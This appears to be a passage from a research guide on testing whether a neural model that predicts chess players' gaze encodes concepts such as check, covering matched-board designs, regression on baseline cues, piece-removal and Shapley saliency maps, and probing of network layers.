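A gaze model can score well overall and still miss the most important object in a picture. Murlidaran and Eckstein removed objects one at a time from their pairs of altered photographs and measured how much people's descriptions changed, to find the object most critical to each scene's meaning. The same object was critical in one photograph of a pair and irrelevant in the other, so its appearance could not explain a difference in gaze. People looked at the critical object more often than at the object where the gaze model DeepGaze II predicted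 the most gaze (p = 0.005). Yet over all fixations, DeepGaze II was about as accurate as a map based on how much each object mattered to the descriptions.

The same would happen with checks. Suppose that players give a king 12% of their gaze when it is safe and 16% when it is in check, and that a model predicts 12% in both cases but is otherwise perfect. On boards with a check, its error costs it

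$$0.16\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.12} + 0.84\log_2\frac{0.84}{0.88} \approx 0.01 \text{ bits per fixation.}$$

If one board in twenty contains a check, the average increase in loss is 0.0005 bits. This is too small to notice in a score table, so the effect of a check has to be measured directly on matched boards.

### Simple cues and their baseline maps

Even on matched boards, the predicted gaze might change for reasons unrelated to the tactic. We can test each alternative explanation by drawing the gaze map it implies and seeing whether that map changes across the boards as the model's does. The table applies this test to four boards, each with a bishop or a knight on c6 and a black king on e8 or f8. Only the bishop with the king on e8 gives check. We measure the combined share of gaze on the king and the possible attacker.

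| Simple cue | Baseline map | Interaction in the check set |
|---|---|---|
| Board centre | A round hill in the middle of the board | Zero |
| Usual gaze | The average of players' maps for the training positions | Zero |
| Presence of a piece | The same hill on every piece | Zero |
| Piece type and value | A hill on every piece, with a separate height for each type | Zero or nearly zero |
| Crowding | Squares are brighter the more of their neighbours hold pieces | Zero |
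| King location | A hill on each king | Zero |
| Attack lines | Squares are brighter the more pieces attack them | Positive |
| Likely next moves | The squares where likely moves start and end are bright | Positive and large |

The number of pieces on the board can't explain an interaction either, because it is the same on all four boards. The two-by-two design controls for most of the cues in the table, but the maps are still useful for judging a model on ordinary positions, where a researcher can use any of them as the baseline $B$ in the information gain formula. If a chess model gains one bit over the board-centre map but nothing over the map with a hill on every piece, it has learned to find pieces.

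A gaze map with a hill on every piece is a strong baseline because people tend to look at the middle of objects. In *Reconciling saliency and object center-bias hypotheses in explaining free-viewing fixations*, Borji and Tanner (2015) recorded 17 people looking at 60 pictures and outlined the objects by hand. Fixations became steadily rarer from the centre of an object to its edge. Contrast and similar visual features also tended to be strongest near the centre, so they combined a map of object centres with a map of those features. The combination predicted gaze better than either map alone, which means that object centres help predict gaze beyond what those features explain. For chess, gaze recorded while players only count the pieces, as in the control task of the threat-counting experiment, would provide a measured version of this baseline.

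The baseline's height for each piece type should come from the positions the model was trained on. Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2023), in *What Do Deep Saliency Models Learn about Visual Attention?*, estimated how much each kind of content adds to or subtracts from a gaze model's predictions. Faces and actions added to predicted gaze, while sky and ground subtracted from it, but the amounts changed when they trained the same network on a different collection of photographs. A chess model trained on mating problems will probably learn a higher value for kings and queens than one trained on openings. If the baseline's heights come from openings, the model trained on mating problems will seem to encode something extra about kings, when the difference comes only from the training positions.

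Attack lines are a simple cue because a network could count them without distinguishing a king from a pawn. When the king is on e8, one attack line ends on its square if the bishop is on c6, and none does if the knight is on c6. When the king is on f8, neither piece attacks its square. A model that brightens any attacked square will therefore show an interaction, even if it treats the king like any other piece. The sets that replace the king with a black knight can reveal this.

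### Why likely moves are hard to rule out

People look at the pieces they are thinking of moving and the squares they might move them to. A network that has learned which moves are likely can therefore predict gaze quite well, and its map will often be bright on the pieces involved in a tactic. A hanging piece will be bright whether the likely move is to take it or to save it. It is very plausible that V3 has learned likely moves in this way, because its first stage of training used labels that a program made from players' moves.

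Check affects the possible moves even more strongly, because it makes most of them illegal. In the check set with the piece on c6, Black has three legal moves when the bishop gives check, all by the king. On each of the other three boards, Black has two king moves and six pawn moves. If every legal move is equally likely, the share of moves that start on the king's square is 100% with the check and 25% on the other boards. The interaction is (100 − 25) − (25 − 25) = 75 percentage points, so a map of likely moves would pass this test easily.

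A network needs some information about checks to predict legal moves reliably, but that information could be quite limited. The network might learn that kings often move in certain arrangements of pieces without representing that the king is under attack, or which piece is attacking it. If its map follows the likely moves everywhere, the map is evidence only that the network predicts moves.

We can separate the two explanations with checks that the king can't answer by moving. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d8 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e2, a bishop on b5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and it is Black's turn (`3R2k1/5ppp/8/1b6/8/8/4rPPP/6K1`). The white rook gives check along the top row. The king can't move because Black's pawns occupy the squares in front of it and the white rook covers f8 and h8. No black piece can take the white rook, so Black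 must block on e8 with the rook or the bishop.

A map of likely moves would be bright on e2, b5 and e8, and dark on the king. If a model's predicted gaze on the king still rises because of the check, likely moves can't explain the rise. The gaze on the white rook is less informative, because the rook stands next to e8 and brightness from that square may spill onto it. To measure the rise, the researcher needs a full two-by-two set of positions built around this one, with the attacker and the king varied as before.

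Hanging pieces are harder to separate from likely moves. The researcher could add a checkmate elsewhere on the board, so that a good player would not capture the hanging piece. But that player might also stop looking at it, and an accurate gaze model should then predict less gaze on it. A lack of extra predicted gaze on the piece would therefore not show whether the model can recognise that it is hanging.

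### Separating the cues by regression

On crowded boards from real games, any edit changes several cues at once, so none isolates the tactic perfectly. A regression can estimate how much each cue contributes while holding the others constant. Hayes and Henderson (2021), in *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features to predict scene attention*, did this for three gaze models. They recorded 334,725 fixations from 100 people looking at 100 photographs for 12 seconds each.

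They first tested whether each model predicted gaze beyond a preference for the centre. For every place a person had looked at, they picked a random place in the same photograph that the person had not looked at. They then predicted which places people had fixated from the model's brightness there, the distance to the centre, and both together. All three models predicted fixations well after this correction.

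They then tested how well several cues explained the brightness of the model's map at the places people fixated. The cues were closeness to the centre, visual contrast, two properties of the outlines in the picture, and "meaning". To measure meaning, they cut the photographs into small round patches and had people rate how informative or recognisable each patch was. All variables were standardised, so a coefficient of 0.45 means that predicted gaze rises by 0.45 standard deviations when the cue rises by one. The coefficient for meaning was 0.33 for MSI-Net, 0.45 for DeepGaze II and 0.28 for SAM-ResNet. The coefficients for contrast were between 0.25 and 0.31. The coefficient for closeness to the centre was 0.38 for MSI-Net and 0.31 for SAM-ResNet, but close to zero (−0.01) for DeepGaze II.

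For chess, each square $s$ of each board $b$ can be one observation:

$$y_{bs} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{centre}_{s} + \beta_2\,\text{usual}_{s} + \beta_3\,\text{type}_{bs} + \beta_4\,\text{crowding}_{bs} + \beta_5\,\text{lines}_{bs} + \beta_6\,\text{moves}_{bs} + \gamma\,\text{check}_{bs} + \varepsilon_{bs}$$

$y_{bs}$ is the share of predicted gaze on the square. The first six cues are the values of the baseline maps at that square, and the type map includes the hills on the kings. The check term is 1 on the square of a king in check and 0 everywhere else, so $\gamma$ is the extra predicted gaze on a checked king that the simpler cues don't account for. For likely moves, the researcher can use the probabilities from a separate network trained to predict players' moves. The regression should include all 64 squares. Hayes and Henderson's second analysis used only places where people had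 looked, which on a chessboard would leave out squares where the model wrongly predicts a lot of gaze.

The researcher should run the same regression on the players' measured gaze. If $\gamma$ is clearly positive for players and near zero for the model, the model is missing something that affects where people look. If $\gamma$ is near zero for both, the model may be accurate.

The squares of one board are not independent, because more gaze on one square means less on the others. Boards from the same set are also very similar. Hayes and Henderson dealt with repeated measurements by letting the average level differ between viewers and between scenes. That would not help here, because the 64 shares on each board add up to 1, so every board has the same average. Better options are to let $\gamma$ itself differ between sets or to calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole sets.

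A regression can separate cues only if they vary independently in the data. If the king moves in reply to every check, the check term and the likely-moves term rise together, and the estimate of $\gamma$ will be very uncertain. The data should therefore include checks that players answer by blocking or capturing, as well as quiet positions where the king is likely to move.

A high coefficient for meaning does not show that a model represents what is going on in a scene. DeepGaze II had the highest of the three models, yet in the experiment with a flip-flop on a bathroom sink, its predicted gaze did not change when an object was out of place. Hayes and Henderson acknowledge that their photographs contained no out-of-place objects, and their raters saw each patch without the rest of the scene. Their regression therefore could not distinguish a model that recognises meaningful objects from one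 that also relates them to their surroundings. A regression on ordinary chess positions could similarly fail to distinguish a model that recognises pieces from one that also encodes attacks between them, so the test needs matched boards as well.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model predicts the following average shares of gaze on the king and the possible attacker together:

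| | King on e8 | King on f8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 0.31 (check) | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.24 | 0.22 |

With the king on e8, replacing the knight with a bishop gives check and adds 0.31 − 0.24 = 0.07. With the king on f8, the same replacement gives no check but still adds 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03. The interaction is 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04, a little over half of the effect found by comparing only the two boards with the king on e8.

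Some of the 0.04 interaction could arise because the model multiplies the contributions of the bishop and the king's square instead of adding them. In that case, the bishop's increase from 0.22 to 0.25 on the f8 boards would become an increase from 0.24 to about 0.273 on the e8 boards. That accounts for only about 0.003 of the 0.04. Multiplication could explain much more if the boards differed more, so researchers should check for it before interpreting an interaction.

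Suppose these are averages over 40 sets with different squares and pieces, and the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.08 between sets. The standard error is $0.08/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.013$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.066. Since the interval excludes zero, the average interaction for sets of this kind is probably positive. The board centre, the usual gaze, and the number and types of pieces can't explain it. Attack lines and likely moves could still explain it, unless the researcher also finds an effect on blocked-only checks and a smaller effect on attacked pieces other than kings.

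The interaction also varies a lot between sets, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A trained network normally gives the same map for the same picture, so this variation reflects real differences between sets rather than measurement noise. If the interactions follow a bell curve, about three sets in ten have a negative one, meaning that the check makes the model predict less gaze on the two pieces than the simple cues would suggest. The researcher should look at which sets these are. If they are mostly long-range checks or checks by knights, the model may respond only to certain familiar kinds of check.

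The calculation treats the 40 sets as independent, which they may not be. If they are eight patterns, each shifted to five places on the board, and the model responds the same way to every copy, there are only eight independent results. The standard error is then about 0.028 and the interval runs from −0.027 to 0.107, which includes zero. Forty different patterns, each used once, would be a much better use of the same number of boards.

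The model's interaction of 0.04 also needs comparing with players' gaze. Suppose 80 players each see one board from every set, so that 20 players see each board. Suppose also that the share of gaze on the two pieces has a standard deviation of 0.15 between players looking at the same board, and that the true interaction varies between sets as much as the model's does. The standard error of the players' average interaction is then about 0.017, so an average of 0.04 would have an interval from about 0.007 to 0.073. The study could just detect an effect of that size, but it couldn't show whether the model's prediction is the right size or off by half.

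## Finding which pieces a prediction depends on

Matched positions take a lot of work to build. To look for the cause of a prediction more quickly, researchers can remove one piece at a time from any position and record how much the prediction changes. Plotting these changes on the board gives an importance map. If a model predicts extra gaze on a king because a bishop is checking it, the predicted gaze on the king should fall when the bishop is removed.

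Researchers developed piece removal to explain the choices of chess engines and neural networks that play chess. Nobody appears to have tried it on a model that predicts where chess players look, so the evidence on how well it works in chess comes from programs that choose moves or evaluate positions.

### How SARFA scores a piece

An engine gives every legal move a value, but measuring how far the best move's value drops without a piece isn't enough to tell whether the move depends on that piece. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a position where White's best move is bishop to b6, which traps Black's rook and queen. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop there. The white queen on d1 plays no part in this, but it gets a high score because White is much worse off without a queen whatever the move. Methods that measure the change in an engine's preferences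 over all moves also give a high score to a black pawn on c6, because without it White would have a second good move.

Their own method is called SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It looks for removals that hurt the chosen move more than the other moves (specificity) and that leave the other moves' values much the same relative to one another (relevance). Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of move $a$ in position $s$, $\hat a$ the chosen move, and $s'$ the position without the piece. SARFA turns the values into shares and calculates how much the chosen move's share drops:

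$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

It then leaves out the chosen move, calculates the shares $R$ of the remaining moves in the same way, and measures how much they shift:

$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} R(s',a)\,\ln\frac{R(s',a)}{R(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

$K$ is 1 if the other moves keep their shares and approaches 0 as the shares change more. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which is low if either of them is low:

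$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Here is an example with invented values for three moves, of which the engine chooses A.

| Removed piece | Values of A, B, C | Drop in A's value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Knight that protects the moved piece | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Uninvolved queen | −7, −8, −9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn that prevents move C | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

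The queen is the most important piece when measured by the simple drop in value, but SARFA gives it zero because removing it lowers the value of all three moves by the same amount. SARFA is less accurate for the pawn, which still scores 0.48 even though move A is exactly as good without it. The pawn would have scored 0.59 with $K$ fixed at 1, so the relevance term lowers the score by only 0.11.

### Tests with experts and players

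To test the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that matter for the correct move in 100 puzzles, and kept the pieces that at least two of them marked. SARFA's area under the curve was 0.92, meaning a marked piece outranked an unmarked one 92% of the time. This was better than the earlier removal methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues. The figure stayed at 0.92 when Puri and colleagues first removed a random unimportant piece from each board.

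The team doesn't report a simple baseline, such as marking the piece that moves, the piece it captures and whatever attacks or defends the square where it lands, which might also do well. Nobody recorded the experts' eye movements, although the team's web page, *Chess Saliency Dataset*, describes the marks as what experts "actually pay attention to". Strong players often look between pieces, so the marks can't replace a gaze map.

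In a second test, 40 players rated 1600 to 2000 worked on 15 puzzles. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text describes the maps by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but according to its table, players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. Either the text or the table must be wrong, which makes the paper's other figures a little less trustworthy.

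If SARFA's figures are right, its maps are useful hints. SARFA explains a move that the engine has already chosen, so a good map reveals part of the solution. A map could highlight the right pieces even if the engine had no general concept of a threat. The main tests also used Stockfish 10, which searches through moves using rules that programmers wrote. We already know that Stockfish detects checks, so the results support SARFA as a way of finding important pieces but don't show whether a trained network has learned what a check is.

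### Changes made for chess

Puri and colleagues list several limits of their method. It can't score kings, because a position without a king is illegal. It gives no score to empty squares, although a rook's attack depends on them. It also removes pieces one at a time, so it can miss pieces that only matter together.

*Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (Fritz and Fürnkranz, 2021) adapts the method to chess. A thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts LIME, which makes many altered versions of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The thesis's version moves pieces as well as removing them, so it can also estimate the king's importance. On 102 puzzles it did about as well as the best existing methods.

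Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, deals with pieces that matter together. He divides an engine's evaluation among the pieces using Shapley values, a way of sharing out a joint result that comes from game theory. Imagine starting with only the two kings and adding the other $n$ pieces one by one. A piece's Shapley value is the change in the evaluation when that piece arrives, averaged over every possible order:

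$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$S$ runs over all groups of the other pieces, and $f$ is White's estimated chance of winning with just those pieces and the kings on the board. Two bare kings are a draw, so $f$ is 0.5 when no other pieces are on the board, and adding all the Shapley values to 0.5 gives the evaluation of the full position. In one example, a white rook with open lines contributes 0.56 to White's chances, while a black rook blocked by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's.

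The method still gives kings no value, even in a famous game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov that Spinnato discusses, where the best move is a quiet king move. Some of the groups also produce illegal positions. Spinnato first tries to repair these by changing whose turn it is and, if that fails, counts them as draws.

The computing time doubles with every extra piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which took his computer about five minutes. A full board has 30 such pieces, which can form over a billion groups. Computing time is less of an obstacle for a gaze network because it doesn't search through moves. At 1,000 boards per second, it would take 16 seconds to test every group that can be formed from 14 pieces. Testing every group from a full board would still take 12 days, so a researcher would have to use a random sample.

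Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, argue that removing or moving a single piece usually changes the whole nature of a position, which makes that piece's contribution hard to isolate. They instead trained a copy of a playing network to predict the original's move preferences. A second network, trained together with the copy, hides as much of the board as it can while still allowing those predictions, so the hidden parts can't influence the copy.

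But in a puzzle with mate in one, the mated king got a low score. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the copy could infer where the king was, because a king and rook often stand in that corner together. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its score rose. A piece can therefore get a low score because its position is easy to infer, even if that position matters. The scores also describe the copy, which may have learned ways to work around hidden pieces that the original network does not use.

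### From moves to gaze

With a gaze model, a researcher can remove the attacker and see whether the predicted gaze on the king falls, but the comparison is complicated because shares of gaze must add up to 100%. Suppose the model puts 12% of its predicted gaze on the king and 10% on the bishop that is checking it. If the bishop is removed and its 10% spreads over the rest of the board in proportion, the king's share rises to 12/0.9 = 13.3%. That rise could hide a fall caused by the end of the check. A researcher can avoid this by leaving the bishop's square out of both totals, so that the king starts at 13.3%. If the king has 12% after the removal, the end of the check may have lowered its share by 1.3 points, even though the raw figure is 12% both times.

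SARFA's formula would also work with squares in place of moves, but it would add little. Changes in gaze are likely to be small, and when $\Delta p$ is much smaller than $K$, the score is close to $2\Delta p$ and barely depends on $K$. For a fall of four percentage points, the score is 0.077 if $K$ is 1 and 0.074 if $K$ is 0.5. Reporting the fall in gaze on the king next to the changes on the other pieces would be clearer. If gaze on every piece near the bishop falls by the same proportion, the effect has little to do with the king.

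Removing one attacker at a time fails when there are two. Suppose a white rook on e1 and a white knight on f6 both check a king on e8, and the model predicts that 14% of a player's gaze will fall on the king if any piece is checking it and 10% otherwise. Removing either piece alone leaves the king in check and the prediction at 14%, so neither piece seems to matter. Shapley values fix this by crediting each piece with two of the four percentage points that the check adds.

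But Shapley values can also credit a piece with a check that isn't on the board. Suppose the knight is replaced with a black bishop on e7, which blocks the rook. The king is safe and gets 10%, and removing the rook changes nothing. The rook's Shapley value is still two points, because in half of the possible orders it is added before the bishop and gives check until the bishop is added. The bishop's value is minus two. Spinnato warns that a Shapley value is not the effect of removing the piece from the actual position. Removing single pieces and then pairs is a better way to test whether a model responds to a check on a particular board.

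A researcher should also test the importance map itself. *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents* compared five methods on four video games and found that one popular method's maps hardly depended on the weights in the network's output layer. Focusing the method on specific actions fixed the problem. For a gaze model, a researcher can similarly score the gaze on one square instead of the change in the whole map, then scramble the model's last layers and check that the importance map changes. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested methods on networks that play the board game Breakthrough by removing the pieces that each method ranked highest and lowest and comparing how often the network then won. The equivalent test for a gaze model is to remove several low-ranked pieces together and see whether the gaze on the king stays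 the same.

### Replacing or moving the attacker

Even a clear fall in predicted gaze on the king doesn't show that the model encodes check. The bishop may matter because it attacks the king, because it makes a king move likely, or because the model predicts more gaze on any king with an enemy piece nearby. If the bishop stands next to the king, some of the gaze predicted for the bishop may also spill over onto the king's square. An importance map gives the bishop a single number, which doesn't separate these possibilities. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers working with Atari games often base explanations on such numbers without testing them.

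*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) sets a stricter standard for language models' explanations of chess moves by requiring that the ideas in them also hold in continuations the model hasn't seen. Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.1% when asked directly, and a method called BinProp raised this to 29.6%. By the same standard, an explanation of a gaze map should predict what happens on other boards.

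Removing a piece also changes the number of pieces on the board and can uncover another tactic. If a white queen on e4 checks a black king on e8 and a white rook is behind the queen on e1, removing the queen leaves the king in check from the rook. Replacing the queen with a white pawn ends the check, because the pawn blocks the rook.

A simpler case is the nine-piece board from the check set, in which a white bishop on c6 checks the black king on e8 (`4k3/5ppp/2B5/8/8/8/5PPP/6K1`). Several edits end the check.

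| Edit | What stays the same | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bishop | All other pieces and their squares | One piece fewer |
| Replace it with a knight | Number of pieces and occupied squares | Different type of piece |
| Move it to c5 | Number and types of pieces | It now covers e7 and f8, next to the king |
| Move the king to f8 | Number and types of pieces, and the bishop's square | The king's own square changes |

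The bishop on c5 is on a dark square, so it can never check a king on e8, a light square. If the predicted gaze on the king falls by a similar amount after each of the first three edits, the number of pieces can't be the reason, since only one of those edits changes it. The type of piece can't explain the fall either, because the bishop on c5 is still a bishop. The king's likely moves could still explain it, because all three edits end the check and free Black's pawns to move. The fourth edit is harder to interpret alone, but removing the bishop from that board as well completes a two-by-two set.

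Replacing or moving a piece also works for testing hanging pieces. In the earlier set, a black pawn on e6 defends a knight on d5 from a white rook. Moving the pawn to e7 makes the knight hang without leaving Black a pawn down, as removing it would.

On crowded boards from real games, removing pieces is most useful as a first search. If a board has 30 pieces besides the kings, scoring them all takes only 31 predictions, one for the unchanged board and one for each piece removed. The researcher can then run the slower tests, which replace or move pieces, on the few whose removal most changes the gaze predicted on the king, and on the actual attacker even if its score is low.

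## Looking for the concept inside the network and testing whether it is used

Changing the board shows which pieces a prediction depends on, but not whether the network has combined them into a fact such as "this king is in check". Probes test whether such a fact can be read from the network's activations, while ablation and steering change the activations to test whether the fact affects the output. Nearly all the evidence for chess comes from networks that play the game. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used these methods on a chess gaze model.

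### Reading check from AlphaZero's layers

Each layer of AlphaZero produces 16,384 activations for a position. To train the probes introduced earlier, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\sigma(w^{T}z_n+b)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|+\lambda|b|$$

where $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ is 1 if the position contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The terms with $\lambda$ penalise large weights and push most of them to zero. The probe then has to find the concept in a few activations and has less room to work it out for itself from many.

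Check, threats and possible captures of the queen became easier for a probe to read over AlphaZero's first several layers. One reason is that the network's small filters need several layers to relate distant pieces, so in the earliest layers a probe can read captures only when the attacker is close to the queen. Mate threats became easier to read throughout the network. But a combined score for all threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use this information and discard it or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Probing only the last layer of a gaze model could therefore miss a concept that an earlier layer holds.

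The penalty on weights can make a probe miss information that the layer holds. Suppose that whenever a queen can be captured, the layer has a high activation on the queen's square. A probe with few weights will cover the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest. To avoid this when testing a gaze model for check, a researcher could read only the activations at the king's location and use the same weights wherever the king stands.

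### What to compare a probe with

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret unless you know how common the concept is. If 5% of positions contain a check, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. One that detects a fifth of the checks and has no false positives is right 96% of the time. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of positions with and without each yes-or-no concept. They reported $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

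Even on balanced positions, a probe can score above chance on the raw board. Kings in check may often stand on unusual squares, for example, and a probe can learn that without any help from the network. A small set of boards removes such cues. Take the nine-piece boards from the check set, but put a white bishop on either b5 or c5 and the black king on either e8 or f8. The bishop on b5 checks a king on e8, and the bishop on c5 checks a king on f8. The other two combinations give no check. Let $s = w^{T}z + b$ be the probe's weighted sum, which is positive when the probe's answer is "check". The pixels on each square depend only on what stands there, so on the raw picture $s$ is a total of separate contributions from the squares, and

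$$s(\text{b5, e8})+s(\text{c5, f8})=s(\text{b5, f8})+s(\text{c5, e8})$$

The two boards on the left contain a check and the two on the right don't. A probe that classified all four correctly would make the left side positive and the right side negative, which is impossible because the two sides are equal. So no probe of this kind can classify more than 75% of such boards correctly from the picture alone.

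The same limit applies to any layer whose units each cover too little of the picture to include both the bishop and the king. This is true of the third block of VGG16, the 2019 gaze model's encoder, where a unit covers about 1.4 squares by the earlier estimate. Units at the end of the fourth block cover about 3.3 squares, enough to include parts of both pieces. If a probe scores 90% there, the encoder has combined information about the two squares.

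A network may encode a concept by accident, because even random weights mix information from neighbouring squares. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, probed networks that learned chess on small boards by playing against themselves. On a 6 by 6 board, their probes could detect a material advantage and a mate threat before training began. When they gave the positions random labels, the corrected accuracy was about zero in every layer, so the probes weren't just memorising. They could detect the concepts early because the untrained network preserved information about the board.

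A gaze model whose encoder learned from photographs needs another comparison, with the same encoder before any training on gaze or chess. The accuracies in this table are invented and refer to sets like the one with the two bishop squares:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The picture of the board | 54% |
| Fourth block, random weights | 63% |
| Fourth block, photograph weights | 78% |
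| Fourth block, after training on gaze | 80% |

Training on gaze accounts for only two percentage points of the last figure. Most of the information was already available from an encoder that had learned to recognise objects. If the encoder were kept frozen, as in the DeepGaze models for photographs, the last two figures would be identical, and the researcher would need to probe the layers after the encoder to see what training on gaze had changed.

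The test also needs to control for piece count, because the number of pieces falls as the game goes on and checks are more likely in some phases than in others. In AlphaZero, piece counts were easy to read from the input and from every layer, at every stage of training. A probe for check could use piece count as a cue. The test should pair each position that contains a check with one that has no check but the same number of pieces, or ideally the same pieces. Positions from the same game should all go into the same set, either training or test, because consecutive positions are nearly identical.

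A network can play well even when a probe finds only a weak representation of a concept. Hammersborg and Strümke's network for a 4 by 5 board played optimally, as far as they could tell, but represented check only weakly throughout its training. They suspect that detecting check was less necessary because of the mix of legal and illegal moves on such a small board. Their network for a 6 by 6 board learned to represent check, mainly in its first and last layers.

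### Concepts that fade on unfamiliar boards

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes still work when the positions look unfamiliar. They studied a playing network with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that reaches grandmaster strength without searching ahead. Their six concepts were strategic, such as knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre, and did not include check, threats or hanging pieces.

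On ordinary chess, the best probe reached about 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, it had fallen to between 50% and 65% for most concepts. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deep layers as drifting away from human concepts, but the information could have moved to activations that two of their three kinds of probe didn't read. Those two read only the activations used to estimate the value of a move. The third kind read all the activations and did worse, perhaps because it had more weights to learn from only 1,500 positions. The layers may also have combined the concepts into something more useful for choosing a move, as AlphaZero may have done with threats.

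They then collected 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labelled 40 positions for each concept. When the researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with their best method. They describe the drops as 10–20%, but across the 18 combinations of concept and method in their results, they range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6.

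They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drop in accuracy could also come from the probes, which were trained on ordinary positions and may have relied on typical arrangements of pieces even if the network didn't. Probes trained on Chess960 itself could help separate the two explanations, but they had only 240 positions to learn from, and many did worse than the probes trained on ordinary chess. A probe on the raw board would also help, because if its accuracy fell by the same amount, we could infer little about the network from the drop.

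A program can label as many Chess960 positions for check as a researcher wants, so this test would take little work to run on a gaze model. The researcher would need to compare its results with those for the random and photograph weights, since unfamiliar boards may make every probe perform worse.

### A perfect detector of check that needed a plus sign

ChessGPT is a network that reads chess games in standard notation and predicts the next character. Earlier researchers had used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express its activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Thirty of these features seemed to classify perfectly whether the player to move was in check. Kutasov and Steinberg examined these thirty features in a five-day project for the training programme ARENA.

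Chess notation puts a plus sign after a move that gives check, although the moves already determine whether there is a check. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, the 30 features were almost never active, even though the king was still in check. The share of the network's predicted moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%. The "perfect" features therefore depended on the plus sign, and nobody could have noticed this in ordinary games, where the sign marks every check.

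The features were also narrower than their label suggests. About half of all the autoencoder's features, not just these 30, were tied to one place in the notation, such as the character after a full stop. Some of the check features responded to only one type of check, such as checks by a knight or by a rook or queen from the side. Many were active only when there was a check but missed many checks, so "perfect" meant that they had no false positives.

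ChessGPT did use the 30 features. When Kutasov and Steinberg raised all of them to 30% of their maximum values in positions without a check, the letter K, which begins a king move, became by far the highest-scoring next character. The features would therefore pass both a probing test and a steering test, even though they depend on a written sign. This dependence showed up only in the edited games. ChessGPT also had some other information about the check, since 60% of its moves in those games were legal, more than Kutasov and Steinberg would expect from a network that ignored the check.

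Screenshots can also give the answer away, because some chess websites put a red glow behind a king in check or highlight the last move. A gaze model trained on them could respond only to the colour, and every probe for check would still succeed. Researchers should redraw the boards without these marks before testing for the concept.

### Holding a concept without acting on it

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the difference between encoding a chess concept and using it. It examines Maia-2, a chess-playing network that predicts human moves. Maia-2 receives the position and the players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to at least 2000. Changing the rating category changes the predicted moves, even with the same weights and board. At low ratings, Maia-2 predicts a beginner's mistakes.

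Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move at some higher rating. They asked whether, at low ratings, the network fails to represent the relevant facts or represents them but doesn't use them to predict the move.

Jiao and colleagues used a program to label 172 concepts. Of these, 128 concern threats on particular squares, 64 for each side. A threat on e5 means that a piece there has more attackers than defenders. This definition includes hanging pieces but leaves out some threats to defended pieces, such as a lone bishop's attack on a rook that a pawn defends. The other concepts include forks, pins, danger to the king and possible captures of the queen, but not check.

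Probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first of Maia-2's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly varied with the rating, as the standard deviation across rating categories averaged 0.57 percentage points per concept. Probes trained at the highest rating still reached about 93% at the lowest, so the network stores the concepts in nearly the same form at every rating.

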